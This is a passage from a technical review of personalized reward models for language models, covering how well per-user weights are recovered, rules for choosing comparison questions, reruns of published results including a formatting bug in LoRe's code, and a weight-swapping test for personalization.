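The coverage is close to 90%, but this is less impressive given the second row, where intervals that ignore the user's choices do just as well and are slightly narrower. Good coverage is expected in both cases because, when the true weights come from the prior, correct Bayesian intervals have the right coverage however uninformative the data are. The test shows that the calculation works. It also shows that 25 comparisons provide rather little information about 16 or more weights, which Shen and colleagues acknowledge.

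Real people's weights aren't drawn from anyone's prior, so the tests with a wrong prior are more useful. Doubling the fitted prior's main parameter, which made it assume that weights were closer to uniform than they really were, lowered coverage of the weights to between 71% and 77%. Random errors in the choices had a much smaller effect, and coverage stayed between 87% and 91% with 15% of the answers flipped. Even these averages can overstate how well the method works, because most of the weights are small and easy to cover, and missing one of the few large weights hardly changes the average.

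The prior does make the weights more stable. Shen and colleagues fitted each simulated user three times to different sets of comparisons, and added up the absolute differences between the resulting weights. The largest possible total is 2. On the task of summarizing X-ray reports, with 25 comparisons, the average total was 0.11 for the Bayesian weights and 1.00 for maximum likelihood. With 100 comparisons, the figures were 0.47 and 0.81. The Bayesian weights varied more with 100 comparisons because with 25 they had barely moved from uniform. Uniform weights would be perfectly stable but contain no information about the person. The language models that acted as judges often preferred the output built from the less stable maximum-likelihood weights.

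### Right predictions from wrong weights

Nobody can observe a real person's true weights. When the basis functions are learned, the weights don't have unique true values, because different sets of functions and weights can make identical predictions. Tests of whether a method recovers the right weights therefore need simulated users and fixed functions.

Bai and colleagues ran a test of this kind before they turned to real users. They took five existing image scores: how well the image matches its caption, how attractive it is, how colorful it is, and the outputs of two models trained on human choices. Five simulated users had known weights on these scores and always chose the image with the higher total. The researchers fitted each user's weights to 100 choices, tested them on 100 others, and repeated the whole procedure three times. A cosine similarity of 1 means that the fitted weights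 have exactly the right proportions:

| True weights | Cosine similarity, fitted weights | Cosine similarity, equal weights | Held-out accuracy, fitted weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0.20, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20) | 0.87 | 1.00 | 90.0% |
| (0.22, 0.17, 0.19, 0.18, 0.24) | 0.87 | 0.99 | 90.7% |
| (0.24, 0.11, 0.18, 0.25, 0.22) | 0.88 | 0.97 | 88.7% |
| (0.38, 0.06, 0.10, 0.26, 0.20) | 0.94 | 0.87 | 90.7% |
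| (0.06, 0.03, 0.44, 0.40, 0.07) | 0.99 | 0.74 | 91.0% |

The equal-weights column is calculated directly from the true weights. For three of the five users, giving every score the same weight would have come closer to the truth than fitting 100 error-free choices did, so a similarity of 0.87 is less impressive than it sounds. The third user's fitted weights were (0.17, 0.00, 0.12, 0.27, 0.44), which give the last score twice its true importance and the second score none. Fitting worked much better for the last user in the table, who cared mainly about two of the scores.

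Yet held-out accuracy was about 90% for every user, and almost as high for the user with the worst-recovered weights as for the user with the best. This is probably because the scores overlap. Four of the five are built on the same model, CLIP, so an image that does well on one will often do well on the others, and a fit can shift weight between them without changing many predictions.

Suppose that in every comparison a person sees, the two options differ by the same amount on two basis functions, such as (1, 1) or (−2, −2). The predictions then depend only on the sum of the two weights. If the person's true weights are (1, 0), the weights (0.5, 0.5) predict every choice equally well, but they incur a smaller penalty when the penalty is centered on zero, because their squares add up to less. The fit will therefore favor them over the true weights, and more comparisons of this kind would not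 correct the mistake.

The misplaced weight does no harm as long as new pairs look like the old ones, but it matters if someone reads the weights as a description of what the person values or uses them to produce new responses. For example, a language model that raises the second quality by 3 and leaves the first unchanged would gain 1.5 points of fitted reward, even though this person doesn't care about the second quality at all.

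Held-out accuracy can also be low when the weights are exactly right, because an inconsistent person's choices are hard to predict. It is therefore a poor measure of how well a method has recovered a person's weights, since it can be too high or too low.

Shen and colleagues prove a general version of the point about overlapping functions. K weights that sum to one can vary in K − 1 directions, and n comparisons give direct information about at most n of them. Ten comparisons on 29 reward functions leave at least 18 of the 28 directions untested, and the estimate in those directions depends on the prior. Repeating similar comparisons doesn't reduce that number. Distinguishing two overlapping functions requires the person to judge a pair of responses on which the functions disagree.

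## Choosing which comparisons to ask a new user

Suppose Carla's next question asks her to compare two responses that are equally concise and equally warm. The difference vector d is (0, 0), so the model gives both the same score whatever her weights are, and her answer reveals nothing about those weights. A question is almost as useless if every plausible set of weights predicts the same answer. A question is useful when plausible sets of weights predict different answers, and a system that chooses its own questions can look for such cases, which researchers call active learning.

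### PReF's rule

PReF measures what it knows about a user by the curvature of the loss. One comparison adds log(1 + e^(−w·d)) to the loss. Its first derivative with respect to w is −σ(−w·d) d, and its second is σ′(w·d) d dᵀ, where σ′(z) = σ(z)(1 − σ(z)). Adding up the comparisons and the penalty gives the Hessian:

H(w) = Σ_i σ′(w·d_i) d_i d_iᵀ + βI.

This is the curvature matrix from Carla's first Newton step, where w was zero and every σ′ was ¼. Where the curvature is high in some direction, the loss rises steeply as the weights move that way, so the answers determine the weights precisely in that direction. Each comparison is weighted by its σ′, which is 0.25 for a toss-up, 0.15 if the model assigned the user's choice a probability of 82%, and only 0.02 if it assigned 98%.

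The next step is a confidence set, a region around the fitted weights w_t that should contain the user's true weights. Shenfeld and colleagues use

(w − w_t)ᵀ H(w_t) (w − w_t) ≤ ζ².

With two basis functions, this set is an ellipse, narrow in the directions of high curvature. It is adapted from a known result for logistic regression, whose set is hard to search because H is evaluated at every candidate w. Evaluating H only at w_t solves that problem but makes the radius ζ grow exponentially with K. In the proof, the extra factor also grows with the number of answers. The guarantee is therefore too loose to be useful in practice, but ζ is the same for every pair, so it doesn't affect which pair the rule picks.

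PReF defines a pair's uncertainty as the largest possible error in its predicted score difference, w_t·d, if the true weights are in the set. To find it, let v = H^(1/2)(w − w_t). The ellipse becomes a circle, ‖v‖ ≤ ζ, and the error becomes v · H^(−1/2)d. This is largest when v has length ζ and points the same way as H^(−1/2)d, so

U(d) = ζ √(dᵀ H⁻¹ d).

The square root is the length of d under the inverse Hessian, which is larger when d points in directions where the user's weights are poorly known. PReF selects the pair with the greatest length for the user to compare.

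### Carla's fifth question

At weights of (1.5, −0.5), the model gives Carla's four choices probabilities of 0.82, 0.88, 0.73 and 0.62. The corresponding values of σ′ are 0.149, 0.105, 0.197 and 0.235. With β = 0.25, and a semicolon between the rows of each matrix,

H = (0.701, 0.092; 0.092, 0.787) and H⁻¹ = (1.449, −0.169; −0.169, 1.291).

Questions can be compared fairly if their difference vectors all have an ordinary length of 1. If the first response is more concise than the second but less warm by the same amount, d is (0.71, −0.71) and its squared length under H⁻¹ is ½(1.449 + 1.291 + 2 × 0.169) = 1.54.

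| The first response is | d | Squared length under H⁻¹ | Predicted chance that Carla picks it | Squared length × σ′(w·d) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More concise | (1, 0) | 1.45 | 0.82 | 0.22 |
| Warmer | (0, 1) | 1.29 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| More concise, less warm | (0.71, −0.71) | 1.54 | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| More concise and warmer | (0.71, 0.71) | 1.20 | 0.67 | 0.27 |

The rule picks the trade-off between concision and warmth. The best unit-length question, (0.84, −0.54), scores 1.56 and is nearly the same trade-off. Carla already answered a similar question in comparison 2, but that answer is now predictable under the model, so comparison 2 counts for about half as much as comparison 3, in which one response was better on both qualities.

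Ranking questions by U selects one that Carla should answer the same way 80% of the time, because the formula for U leaves out σ′ for the new question. The answer will add σ′(w·d) d dᵀ to the Hessian, which multiplies its determinant by 1 + σ′(w·d) dᵀH⁻¹d. The last column of the table gives the second term, and by this measure it would be better to ask about warmth alone. The choice matters little here, since either question would reduce the combined variance of the two weights by about 0.3. It matters much more when some pairs differ by larger amounts. A difference of (5, −5) has a squared length of 77, but the model gives one answer a probability above 99.99%, so the term in the last column would be only 0.003.

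PReF's choice has some merit. The 80% prediction depends on weights that four answers have barely determined, and lowering or raising the score difference by one standard deviation changes the prediction to 54% or 93%. A surprising answer would correct a large error. However, the question points in nearly the same direction as Carla's fitted weights, so much of what the answer can reveal is how strongly Carla holds these preferences, which doesn't affect which response Carla likes best.

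### Asking where the answer is uncertain

*Comparison-based Active Preference Learning for Multi-dimensional Personalization* (Oh, Lee and Ok, 2024) keeps a distribution over the user's weights and asks the question whose predicted answer, averaged over this distribution, is closest to 50–50.

A prediction can be 50–50 because half of the plausible weights give the first response a 90% chance of being preferred and the other half give it 10%. The answer then reveals a lot about the user's weights. A prediction can also be 50–50 because all of the plausible weights give the first response a 50% chance, in which case the answer reveals nothing about them. Expected information gain distinguishes these cases. It is the total uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if the weights were known, which is 0.53 bits in the first case and zero in the second.

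Oh and colleagues mostly avoid the problem by assuming, when they choose a question, that the user always picks the response with the higher score. Each plausible set of weights then predicts a definite answer, so an even split means that different sets predict different answers. The rule can still select two responses that the user finds almost equally good, since it ignores the size of the difference between their scores.

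### Making the pair

PReF can generate a comparison instead of searching for one. Among vectors d of a fixed length, dᵀH⁻¹d is largest when d points along ν, the eigenvector of H⁻¹ with the largest eigenvalue. PReF steers a language model to generate one response with basis scores close to ½ν and another with scores close to −½ν. For Carla, these targets would be about (0.42, −0.27) and (−0.42, 0.27). The first comparison is random because H is βI before the user has given any answers, so all directions are equally uncertain.

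The scores will miss their targets somewhat, since a language model can't produce every combination of qualities for every prompt. If the system computes d from the responses it actually generated, the question will be less informative than planned, but the fit will still be correct.

### How many questions this saves

With simulated users, 15 questions chosen by PReF did as well as more than 40 random ones. Part of this saving would come from covering all the directions evenly. Suppose there are six basis functions and both answers to every question are equally likely. If random pairs vary equally on all the functions, the error variance after n random questions is proportional to 1/(n − 7), compared with 1/n for perfectly even coverage with differences of the same average size. Fifteen evenly spread questions would then match 22 random ones.

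The rest of the saving probably comes from avoiding pairs that differ too little. If random pairs typically differ by 1 on concision but only 0.3 on warmth, a pair that differs by 1 on warmth provides about 11 times as much information about the warmth weight as a typical random pair. Asking everybody the same 15 good questions might therefore achieve much of PReF's saving. Shenfeld and colleagues compared their rule only with random questions, not with a fixed list. Their human study doesn't measure the saving, because all 28 volunteers received chosen questions.

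Other results suggest a smaller reduction in the number of questions needed. In *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026), simulated users rated how much they wanted qualities such as humor or formal definitions. Five questions chosen by information gain or a similar rule worked as well as six random ones. Learning which preferences go together mattered far more than how the questions were chosen. Without those correlations, the results stayed close to those from using the population average and asking no questions.

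There is little evidence from real people. In *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces*, Peng, Bigham and Wu (2026) asked 20 people to judge the same 600 pairs of AI-generated phone screens. They treated each person in turn as a new user, modeled that person as a mixture of the other 19, and chose eight questions by expected information gain. The answers raised held-out accuracy from 61.1% to 62.1%. The experiment didn't include random questions for comparison, so it doesn't show how many questions the method saved, though the one-point gain left little room for savings.

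### Planning all the questions in advance

PReF chooses one question at a time, whereas optimal experimental design, an older branch of statistics, plans the whole set before anyone answers. *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design* (Schacht, Sheebaelhamd et al., 2026) applies it to image generation. Users choose one of four images, and each user's reward is a weighted sum of the 768 numbers in the embedding of the image's prompt. The method therefore has to estimate 768 weights per user, without basis functions learned from other people.

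The plan maximizes the Fisher information, which is the curvature that one can expect from the answers. If p_q is the probability of choosing option q and φ_q is its feature vector, one question contributes

Σ_q p_q φ_q φ_qᵀ − φ̄ φ̄ᵀ, where φ̄ = Σ_q p_q φ_q.

This measures how widely the options are spread. With two options it reduces to p(1 − p) d dᵀ, the same term as in PReF's Hessian. The probabilities depend on weights that are still unknown, so Schacht and colleagues treat all options as equally likely. Like PReF's rule, the plan therefore does not down-weight questions with predictable answers.

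*Sample-efficient Personalization of Large Language Model Alignment with Multidimensional User Preference Data* (2026) adds these contributions to the penalty to get a matrix I, then minimizes Tr(V I⁻¹). The matrix V specifies which predictions matter, here comparisons between words for similar aspects of style. This makes sense because a user needs good predictions more than precise weights. The paper also reports that another selection rule worked better than choosing pairs by information gain about the weights.

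Schacht and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the expected squared error of the fitted weights is at most C times the inverse of the Fisher information at the true weights. C is (1 − r)^(−4), where r is between 0 and 1 and limits how far the fit can be from the truth. If r is 0.5, C is 16, so the bound can be loose. They also prove that their algorithm finds the best possible plan, but only for the simplified objective and a fixed vocabulary. The computation takes about ten minutes for 5,000 words and phrases, and the same plan works for every user.

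The main test used GPT-4.1-mini to simulate users who each wanted one of ten styles. After training, the model predicted 60.4% of held-out choices with planned questions and 51.1% with random ones, where guessing would give 25%. Planning did worse for three styles, including forest scenes, where accuracy was 45.0% with planned questions and 67.8% with random ones. The average gain of 9.4 points has a standard error of about 5, so it could be due to chance. Each method also seems to have been tested on held-out questions of its own kind, and answers to planned questions may be easier to predict because the options are more varied. These figures are for 50 rounds of six choices, or 300 answers per user, far more than a new user would give.

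The only human evidence is a set of sample images from one participant, who happened to like forests.

### What can go wrong

Careless answers remove more information than their frequency suggests. If a person gives the opposite of their intended answer 15% of the time, a toss-up question loses about half its information, and a question like Carla's, with an 80% prediction, loses more than 60%. The Hessian still gives every answer full weight, so the system becomes too confident.

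To allow for wrong answers, Oh and colleagues never rule out any weights completely. Each answer multiplies the plausibility of the weights that agree with it by 1 − γ and that of the others by γ. If γ is 0.2, one answer changes the odds between the two groups by a factor of four, and a later answer can reverse that change. In simulations, their method estimated weights more accurately than the alternatives at every noise level tested, including one where 10% to 20% of answers were wrong.

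People may also overlook a quality. If Carla notices only that one response is shorter, the model will still treat her choice as evidence about her preference for warmth. To address this, the robot in *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), a study of robots that learn from comparisons, directs the person's attention to certain features in each question, and the model of that answer leaves out the other features.

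Errors in the basis functions are harder to fix, because choosing extreme pairs also selects for error. Suppose the true differences in warmth and the errors in measuring them have equal variance. A measured difference of 3 then corresponds to a true difference of 1.5 on average, and the system will overestimate how much it has learned. Generated pairs may make this worse if they are unlike the responses used to learn the basis functions. If the user cares about something that none of the basis functions measure, the system can't discover it, whichever comparisons it asks about.

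Finally, people get tired of making comparisons. Peng and colleagues estimate that eight comparisons of phone screens take two to three minutes. At that pace, 15 would take about four to six minutes and 40 would take ten to fifteen, and comparing long chatbot responses would probably take longer. Nobody knows how many questions people would tolerate in ordinary use. A system could instead learn from what users do anyway, such as which of two drafts they keep, but it would lose much of its control over which comparisons they make.

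## Whether personal weights improve predictions

Fitting weights for each person is worthwhile only if they predict that person's choices better than a shared reward model does. They usually do for simulated users. For real people, the reported gains range from zero to ten percentage points, and the largest gain comes from a paper whose released code had a serious fault.

### Simulated users

Shenfeld and colleagues compared PReF with VPL and PAL on Attributes, in which GPT-4o plays 84 users:

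| Answers from the new user | PReF | VPL | PAL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 77% | 78% | 56% |
| 10 | 83% | 80% | 59% |
| 20 | 85% | 80% | 61% |

VPL does as well as PReF with five answers but stops improving after ten. Shenfeld and colleagues take this as a sign that its encoder makes poor use of many examples. (Their text describes the figures as AUC, a measure of how well predictions separate the two outcomes, while the caption calls them win rates of the responses produced. They are safer as a ranking of the methods than as accuracies.)

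PReF also beat a shared reward model by 10% to 15% in AUC when new users had given fewer than ten answers. But Attributes is about as favorable to personal weights as a dataset can be. Each simulated user has two traits, and the 84 users cover every possible combination. So for each pair of opposites, such as verbose and concise, 12 users prefer one, 12 prefer the other, and 60 have no instructions about either. The opposite preferences cancel out, so a shared model can learn only the preferences that GPT-4o shows in every role.

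The selection of pairs also favored personal weights in the tests of RFM that used existing reward models in place of users. Barreto and colleagues left out pairs on which these models mostly agreed. On each remaining pair, a predictor that gives every user the same answer can be right for at most five of the eight models used with UltraFeedback, or seven of the ten used with PersonalLLM. RFM succeeded in most of these tests, but the selection had already limited how accurate the shared model could be.

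Barreto and colleagues suspect that RFM's advantage would be larger with real individuals, because each reward model was trained on many people's choices, which averages out some of their differences. This is plausible, but people also often give different answers to the same question, which a reward model never does, and this inconsistency would reduce the advantage.

On PersonalLLM, which simulates each user as a weighted mixture of ten reward models, Bose and colleagues reported 93.8% accuracy for LoRe and 86.4% for a shared model when users were most varied, and 96.0% and 93.2% when they were most alike. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, the paper that introduced VRF, repeated the comparison with a small language model whose parameters were all trained. On the most varied users, LoRe scored 89.0%, slightly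 below the shared model's 90.4%, while VRF scored 95.3%. PReF predicted 94.4% of seen users' choices but only 81.1% of unseen users' choices.

A factorized reward doesn't always improve on a shared model, even when users' preferences have exactly the form it assumes, as they do here. Two of the three methods failed to beat the shared model overall.

### Reported gains on real people

Bose and colleagues reported the largest gain in accuracy for real people. On PRISM, LoRe predicted 71.0% of unseen users' choices, compared with 61.0% for a shared model. This is surprisingly good, given that those users supplied fewer than four comparisons each on average. With five or fewer comparisons per user, RFM did worse than a shared model, even though its simulated users never contradicted themselves.

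Two later studies ran LoRe again alongside their own methods: Cai and colleagues, who introduced Meta Reward Modeling, and *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*. Here are the accuracies averaged over seen and unseen users, with 150 training comparisons per seen user in the case of Reddit TL;DR:

| Dataset | Paper introducing | Shared model | LoRe | The paper's own new method |
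| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PRISM | LoRe | 62.5% | 71.0% | (LoRe) |
| PRISM | Meta Reward Modeling | 64.4% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
| PRISM | VRF | 60.1% | 60.0% | 61.8% |
| Reddit TL;DR | LoRe | 63.7% | 66.5% | (LoRe) |
| Reddit TL;DR | Meta Reward Modeling | 68.1% | 68.6% | 69.3% |
| Reddit TL;DR | VRF | 60.9% | 61.7% | 62.9% |

The three papers prepared the data differently and did not all use the same language model, so comparisons within a row are the most reliable. On PRISM, LoRe's 8.5-point lead over the shared model disappeared in both reruns. On Reddit TL;DR, the lead shrank from 2.8 points to less than one.

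A weak baseline probably explains part of LoRe's published lead over a shared model on Reddit TL;DR. Bose and colleagues and Cai and colleagues both used fixed embeddings from a Skywork reward model and split the same 40 labelers into two groups of 20. But Cai and colleagues' shared model scored 68.1%, higher than LoRe's score in the original paper. If Bose and colleagues had trained their shared model equally well, LoRe might have had no lead.

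Cai and colleagues say that most personal methods improve only slightly on a shared model. On PRISM, none of the six earlier methods they tested beat the shared model, including those that put a user's past choices into the model's input instead of fitting weights. Their own method beat it by half a point. They also report 65.3% for a version of their method that used embeddings from a newer reward model, but the shared model in the comparison did not have those embeddings.

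The half-point gain could come from better training of the shared parts, because Meta Reward Modeling learns its basis functions and starting weights differently from the baseline. Cai and colleagues removed several components of the method in turn, but they did not test the finished model with per-user adaptation switched off, which would have shown how much of the gain comes from that adaptation.

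VRF's lead over the shared model on PRISM was larger, at 1.7 points. The lead is probably real, since results varied by only 0.3 to 0.5 points across five runs, but it is less clear that the personal weights produced it. VRF's training loss makes predictions more cautious where the basis functions disagree. Replacing it with the ordinary logistic loss lowered accuracy from 61.8% to 58.2%, and leaving out the term that keeps the shared Gaussians apart had the same effect. Both versions still gave every user personal weights, but each change in training lowered accuracy by about twice VRF's lead, leaving it below that of the shared model.

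VRF's advantage over PAL, its best competitor on unseen PRISM users, was largest when each user had supplied only one comparison. Because one comparison contains very little information about a person, this suggests that the advantage comes less from learning individual tastes than from having a better default for everybody or losing less accuracy when adapting to a user.

### The formatting fault in LoRe's code

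Eldagla and colleagues later described a bug in the code that Bose and colleagues had released with their paper. The code stored each chosen response as plain text but each rejected response as a list, so the rejected responses reached the language model with square brackets and quotation marks around them. A model could therefore identify the chosen response in almost every pair from the brackets, without learning anything about what people like.

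Testing on held-out comparisons doesn't catch this kind of fault, because the held-out pairs contain the same brackets. The fault also made all the basis functions converge on the same bracket detector. Under the simplex constraint, a weighted average of K identical functions is that same function whatever the weights are, so the model treated every user identically even though it was extremely accurate.

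Eldagla and colleagues formatted both responses the same way and discarded the 151 conversation turns, out of 12,999, that had no rejected response. LoRe's held-out accuracy then fell from about 0.98 to about 0.59, no better than the original reward model that supplied its embeddings.

They do not name the dataset for these two figures, but it was very probably PRISM. The original reward model's accuracy is 0.590 on their version of PRISM and 0.636 on Community Alignment, and they say they had to recompute the PRISM embeddings because of the fault. They do not show that the fault affected Reddit TL;DR or PersonalLLM, the other two datasets in Bose and colleagues' paper.

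It is also unclear how the fault affected the published figures. Eldagla and colleagues report that private correspondence with Bose and colleagues indicated that it had affected them. However, LoRe's published accuracy on PRISM was 71.0%, far below 98%. The shared model in that table was also a linear layer on the same embeddings, so it could have learned to detect brackets just as easily, but it scored 62.5%. The published table probably didn't come from the released code exactly as it stands. I would disregard the 71.0% and rely on the reruns.

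Neither paper that reran LoRe mentions whether it reused the faulty code. Their results are very unlikely to have been affected by the same problem, because any trained model, including the shared one, could have exploited the brackets, and no model in either paper scored above 66% on PRISM.

### Separating the shared part from the personal part

Correcting the data removes one false source of accuracy, but a model with personal weights can still predict better than an existing reward model just by learning what its users have in common, since the existing model was trained on other people's choices. The effect of the personal weights has to be measured separately from the effect of learning these shared preferences.

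Eldagla and colleagues' model splits each user's weights into a common part, w̄, and a personal deviation, δ_u, so it is suited to testing whether personal weights improve predictions. After training, one can set every δ_u to zero, which leaves a single reward function for the whole population, and measure how much accuracy drops.

The model was trained on English conversations from 200 people in Community Alignment. It predicted held-out choices about 3 percentage points better than the original reward model, but nearly all of the improvement came from learning the population's common taste. Setting each person's deviations from the common weights to zero lowered accuracy by 0.07 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 0.19 points across different runs and numbers of basis functions. That is a net change of about six predictions on the 9,010 held-out pairs.

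Eldagla and colleagues tested whether the strong penalty on deviations had kept the model from learning personal tastes by repeating the fit with nine penalty strengths, including zero. The deviations made no reliable difference at any strength. With no penalty, their contribution was −0.0012, with a standard deviation of 0.0024. They also did not help among the 141 users with at least 200 pairs, or the 37 with at least 250.

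In the model with one basis function, a user's deviation can change which response the user is predicted to prefer only if it makes their total weight negative, which reverses every prediction for that user. This happened in 13 of 1,000 fits of individual users, so almost no users' choices looked like the opposite of the majority's.

Setting the deviations to zero after training does not show whether they helped during training by absorbing individual quirks that would otherwise have distorted w̄. The strong penalty limited how much they could do this, but training a model without deviations would have settled the question.

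Personal weights might still help new users, for whom the basis functions are already fixed and only a few numbers have to be learned. To test this, Eldagla and colleagues trained the shared parts on 140 people and fitted a deviation for each of the other 60:

| Pairs from each new user | Accuracy with population part only | Accuracy with personal deviation | Difference, in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
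| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% | −1.2 ± 1.3 |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% | −1.1 ± 1.0 |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% | −0.3 ± 0.4 |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% | −0.5 ± 0.3 |

The original reward model reached 63.8% for these people. The population part raised this by almost 3 points, as much as it did for people whose choices it was trained on. Adding a personal deviation never improved the average further, though with only three runs, the small losses in the last column are not strong evidence of harm.

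Another result from the same paper suggests that comparisons with a shared model can mislead, because the shared model's accuracy depends on how it was fitted. Eldagla and colleagues also used logistic regression to fit a single direction to everyone's training pairs. Like the population part, it is a linear function of the same embeddings and gives all users the same reward. It was 57.6% accurate on PRISM, compared with 63.3% for the population part. On Community Alignment the figures were 64.9% and 70.5%, from a separate fit on one split of the data.

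Two shared models of the same form can differ by more than five points, presumably because their training limits overfitting differently. This gap is several times the lead that either Meta Reward Modeling or VRF had over a shared model on PRISM. If a personal model beats a poorly fitted shared model by two or three points, better fitting may explain the whole lead.

### Planted preferences

A method may find no differences between users because it cannot detect them. To test for this, Eldagla and colleagues built differences into artificial data and checked whether their model recovered them.

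One test used the 60 synthetic personas described earlier and prompts that did not appear in training. All the personas judged the same pool of responses. If the researchers had written separate responses for each persona, a model could have learned to recognize which response was written for the persona, and a single shared function would have been enough to predict the judgments.

On one split of this data, the held-out accuracies were:

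| Reward used to predict a persona's choices | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Original reward model | 0.48 |
| One function fitted to all personas | 0.52 |
| Function fitted to that persona | 0.91 |
| The persona's true reward | 1.00 |

The method can clearly find personal tastes when they are strong and people often disagree. It was much worse at telling the personas apart, and in a related test it matched only about half of them more closely to their own true direction than to another persona's. A model can make good predictions for a person without identifying exactly what that person wants.

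The personas differ from real users in many ways, so the researchers also added an artificial preference to real data. They took the embedding differences between chosen and rejected responses in PRISM and picked a direction, which was either random or matched a concept such as fluency. They removed each difference's component along that direction, divided the users into two groups, and shifted the differences so that one group preferred more of the quality and the other preferred less. Each user had 15 response pairs.

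The model's accuracy rose from 0.54 without a planted preference to about 0.83 with one. A function fitted to each user separately reached 0.88, and a single function fitted to all users reached 0.57. So 15 pairs per person can be enough for personal weights to improve predictions.

However, the planted preference was very strong. Its size was half the typical length of the difference between two responses. If these differences were spread evenly over all 4,096 dimensions of the embedding, a typical difference along any one direction would be about 1/64 of the full length, and the planted signal would be about 32 times as large. Real embeddings are less even, so the true ratio depends on the direction, but the signal is still far from subtle. The only other strength tested was eight times larger.

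The test therefore rules out two groups of people with sharply opposed preferences about one prominent quality, at least if the embeddings represent that quality. It doesn't show that the model would detect a mild preference for humor, or several weak tastes that vary from person to person. Eldagla and colleagues acknowledge that they could have missed weaker or differently encoded preferences.

### What the null result could have missed

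The most serious limitation is that all of Eldagla and colleagues' results use frozen embeddings from one reward model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B. Like any shared reward model, it may not have retained the features on which people disagree. Even if the embeddings contain those features, a weighted sum of their numbers may be too simple to express some tastes.

The VRF experiments bear on this objection because the researchers trained the language model along with the basis functions. VRF's lead of 1.7 points on PRISM suggests that frozen embeddings hide at most a modest amount of personal information. A larger language model didn't help much either. When the researchers trained small added matrices in models of different sizes, VRF's accuracy rose from 60.9% with 0.6 billion parameters to 61.6% with 8 billion.

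Other kinds of personal reward model may do better. *P-GenRM* (2026) uses a generative reward model, which writes an evaluation before giving a score. On a benchmark made from PRISM and Chatbot Arena, a collection of people's votes between chatbots, it improved on the previous best result by an average of 2.77% with an 8-billion-parameter model and 1.99% with a 70-billion-parameter one. These comparisons are with earlier personal methods, and the model differs too much from a factorized reward for its results to support using weights on basis functions. Its improvement does suggest that the null result may not apply to personalization in general.

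A shortage of comparisons is a good explanation for the results on PRISM but a weaker one for those on Community Alignment. In Eldagla and colleagues' version of PRISM, the median user had only 15 pairs for testing. In Community Alignment, the median user had 225 pairs in total. Choosing one response out of four can produce three pairs, so those 225 pairs could come from about 75 choices and contain somewhat less information than 225 separate choices would. But 75 choices is far more than most people would make to set up a chatbot. If personal weights only begin to help after several hundred choices, they lose their main practical advantage.

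Using only English conversations may have mattered more, since it probably removed many of the differences between the dataset's five countries. But the dataset's responses were deliberately varied, which should have made personal tastes easier to detect than in ordinary use.

It would help to repeat the analysis in all the languages, with a language model trained on data that record who made each choice. So far, the evidence from real people is consistent with a gain from personal weights of zero to about two points, and does not support a gain close to the ten points in LoRe's published table.

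### Predicting with somebody else's weights

A simple test of whether a model's weights are personal is to predict each user's choices with the weights of another user, picked at random. This changes only the match between users and weights, since the basis functions, training method and number of parameters stay the same. If accuracy doesn't fall, the weights contain nothing about the individual that helps predict their choices, even if the model predicts better than one with shared weights.

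Suppose half of the users like some quality, half dislike it, and a model correctly predicts 90% of each user's choices from that user's own weights. Another user chosen at random would share the first user's preference about half the time. The other user's weights would then predict 90% of the first user's choices when the two agree and 10% when they disagree, or about 50% on average. If all users had similar tastes, another user's weights would predict about as well as the user's own.

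Most real cases lie in between, because even people with distinct tastes agree about a lot. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a test of how well reward models judge responses by individual users' criteria, found that models with no information about the user still did better than chance, which the paper attributes to overlap between personal and general criteria. High accuracy by itself is therefore weak evidence of personalization.

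The swap is also more sensitive than a comparison with the population average. Consider a user's score difference between two responses. Let s² be the variance, across users, of its true deviation from the population average, and let ν be the variance of the error in estimating that deviation from a few comparisons. If the errors are independent and there is no penalty, the average squared error of the predicted difference is

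- ν with the user's own fitted weights,
- s² with the population average,
- 2s² + ν with another user's fitted weights.

A user's own weights predict better than the average weights only if ν is smaller than s². However large ν is, their expected squared error is 2s² lower than that of another user's weights, because both sets contain the same amount of estimation error. If s² = 0.2 and ν = 0.6, which is roughly the error calculated earlier for six basis functions and 40 comparisons, the squared error is 0.6 for the user's own weights, 0.2 for the average and 1.0 for another user's weights. Personal weights would do worse than the average here, but swapping users' weights would still show that people differ and that the weights have captured some of that difference. The developer would then know to collect more comparisons or strengthen the penalty instead of giving up on personal weights.

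For the same reason, passing the test isn't enough to justify using personal weights. In this example, the population average predicts best. A developer needs the swap to check whether the weights contain personal information, and the comparison with the population average to check whether they contain enough of it to be useful.

A strong penalty makes the test less sensitive. If it shrinks every fitted deviation to a fraction c of its size, the difference in squared error between using a person's own weights and borrowed ones falls from 2s² to 2cs². When c is close to zero, everyone has nearly the same weights, so swapping them changes little even if people's tastes differ greatly. The test should therefore include a fit with a weak penalty.

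As a control, Eldagla and colleagues compared the accuracy of each user's own weights with that of another user's. On the synthetic personas, the user's own weights were more accurate by 0.40 on average over four runs. On PRISM and Community Alignment, the difference was approximately zero. Because of the effect of the penalty, I find this near-zero difference most convincing alongside their other result, that the deviations added nothing on Community Alignment even without the penalty.

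The main experiments on LoRe, PReF, RFM, Meta Reward Modeling and VRF compare each method with shared models and with rival methods, but do not swap weights between users. Swapping would almost certainly make predictions worse for PReF and RFM on simulated users, because the researchers gave those users different tastes. On PRISM, where Meta Reward Modeling leads by 0.5 points and VRF by 1.7, it could show whether those leads depend at all on using each person's own weights. The test requires no new data or training, only a second pass over the held-out comparisons with the weights shuffled.

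## Whether the basis functions can be read as values

Papers on personal reward models often describe the basis functions as if each stood for a quality that can be named. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, for example, describes each of VRF's functions as a distinct style, such as conciseness, formality or empathy. If such names were accurate, users could read their weights to see what the system has inferred about them, and researchers could learn what people disagree about. But good predictions don't show that the names are accurate, because many different sets of basis functions make exactly the same predictions.

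### Many sets of functions, one set of predictions

Take concision and warmth again, and replace them with their sum and their difference. Ana's weights of (1, 0.5) on concision and warmth become (0.75, 0.25) on the new functions, because

0.75 (concision + warmth) + 0.25 (concision − warmth) = 1 · concision + 0.5 · warmth.

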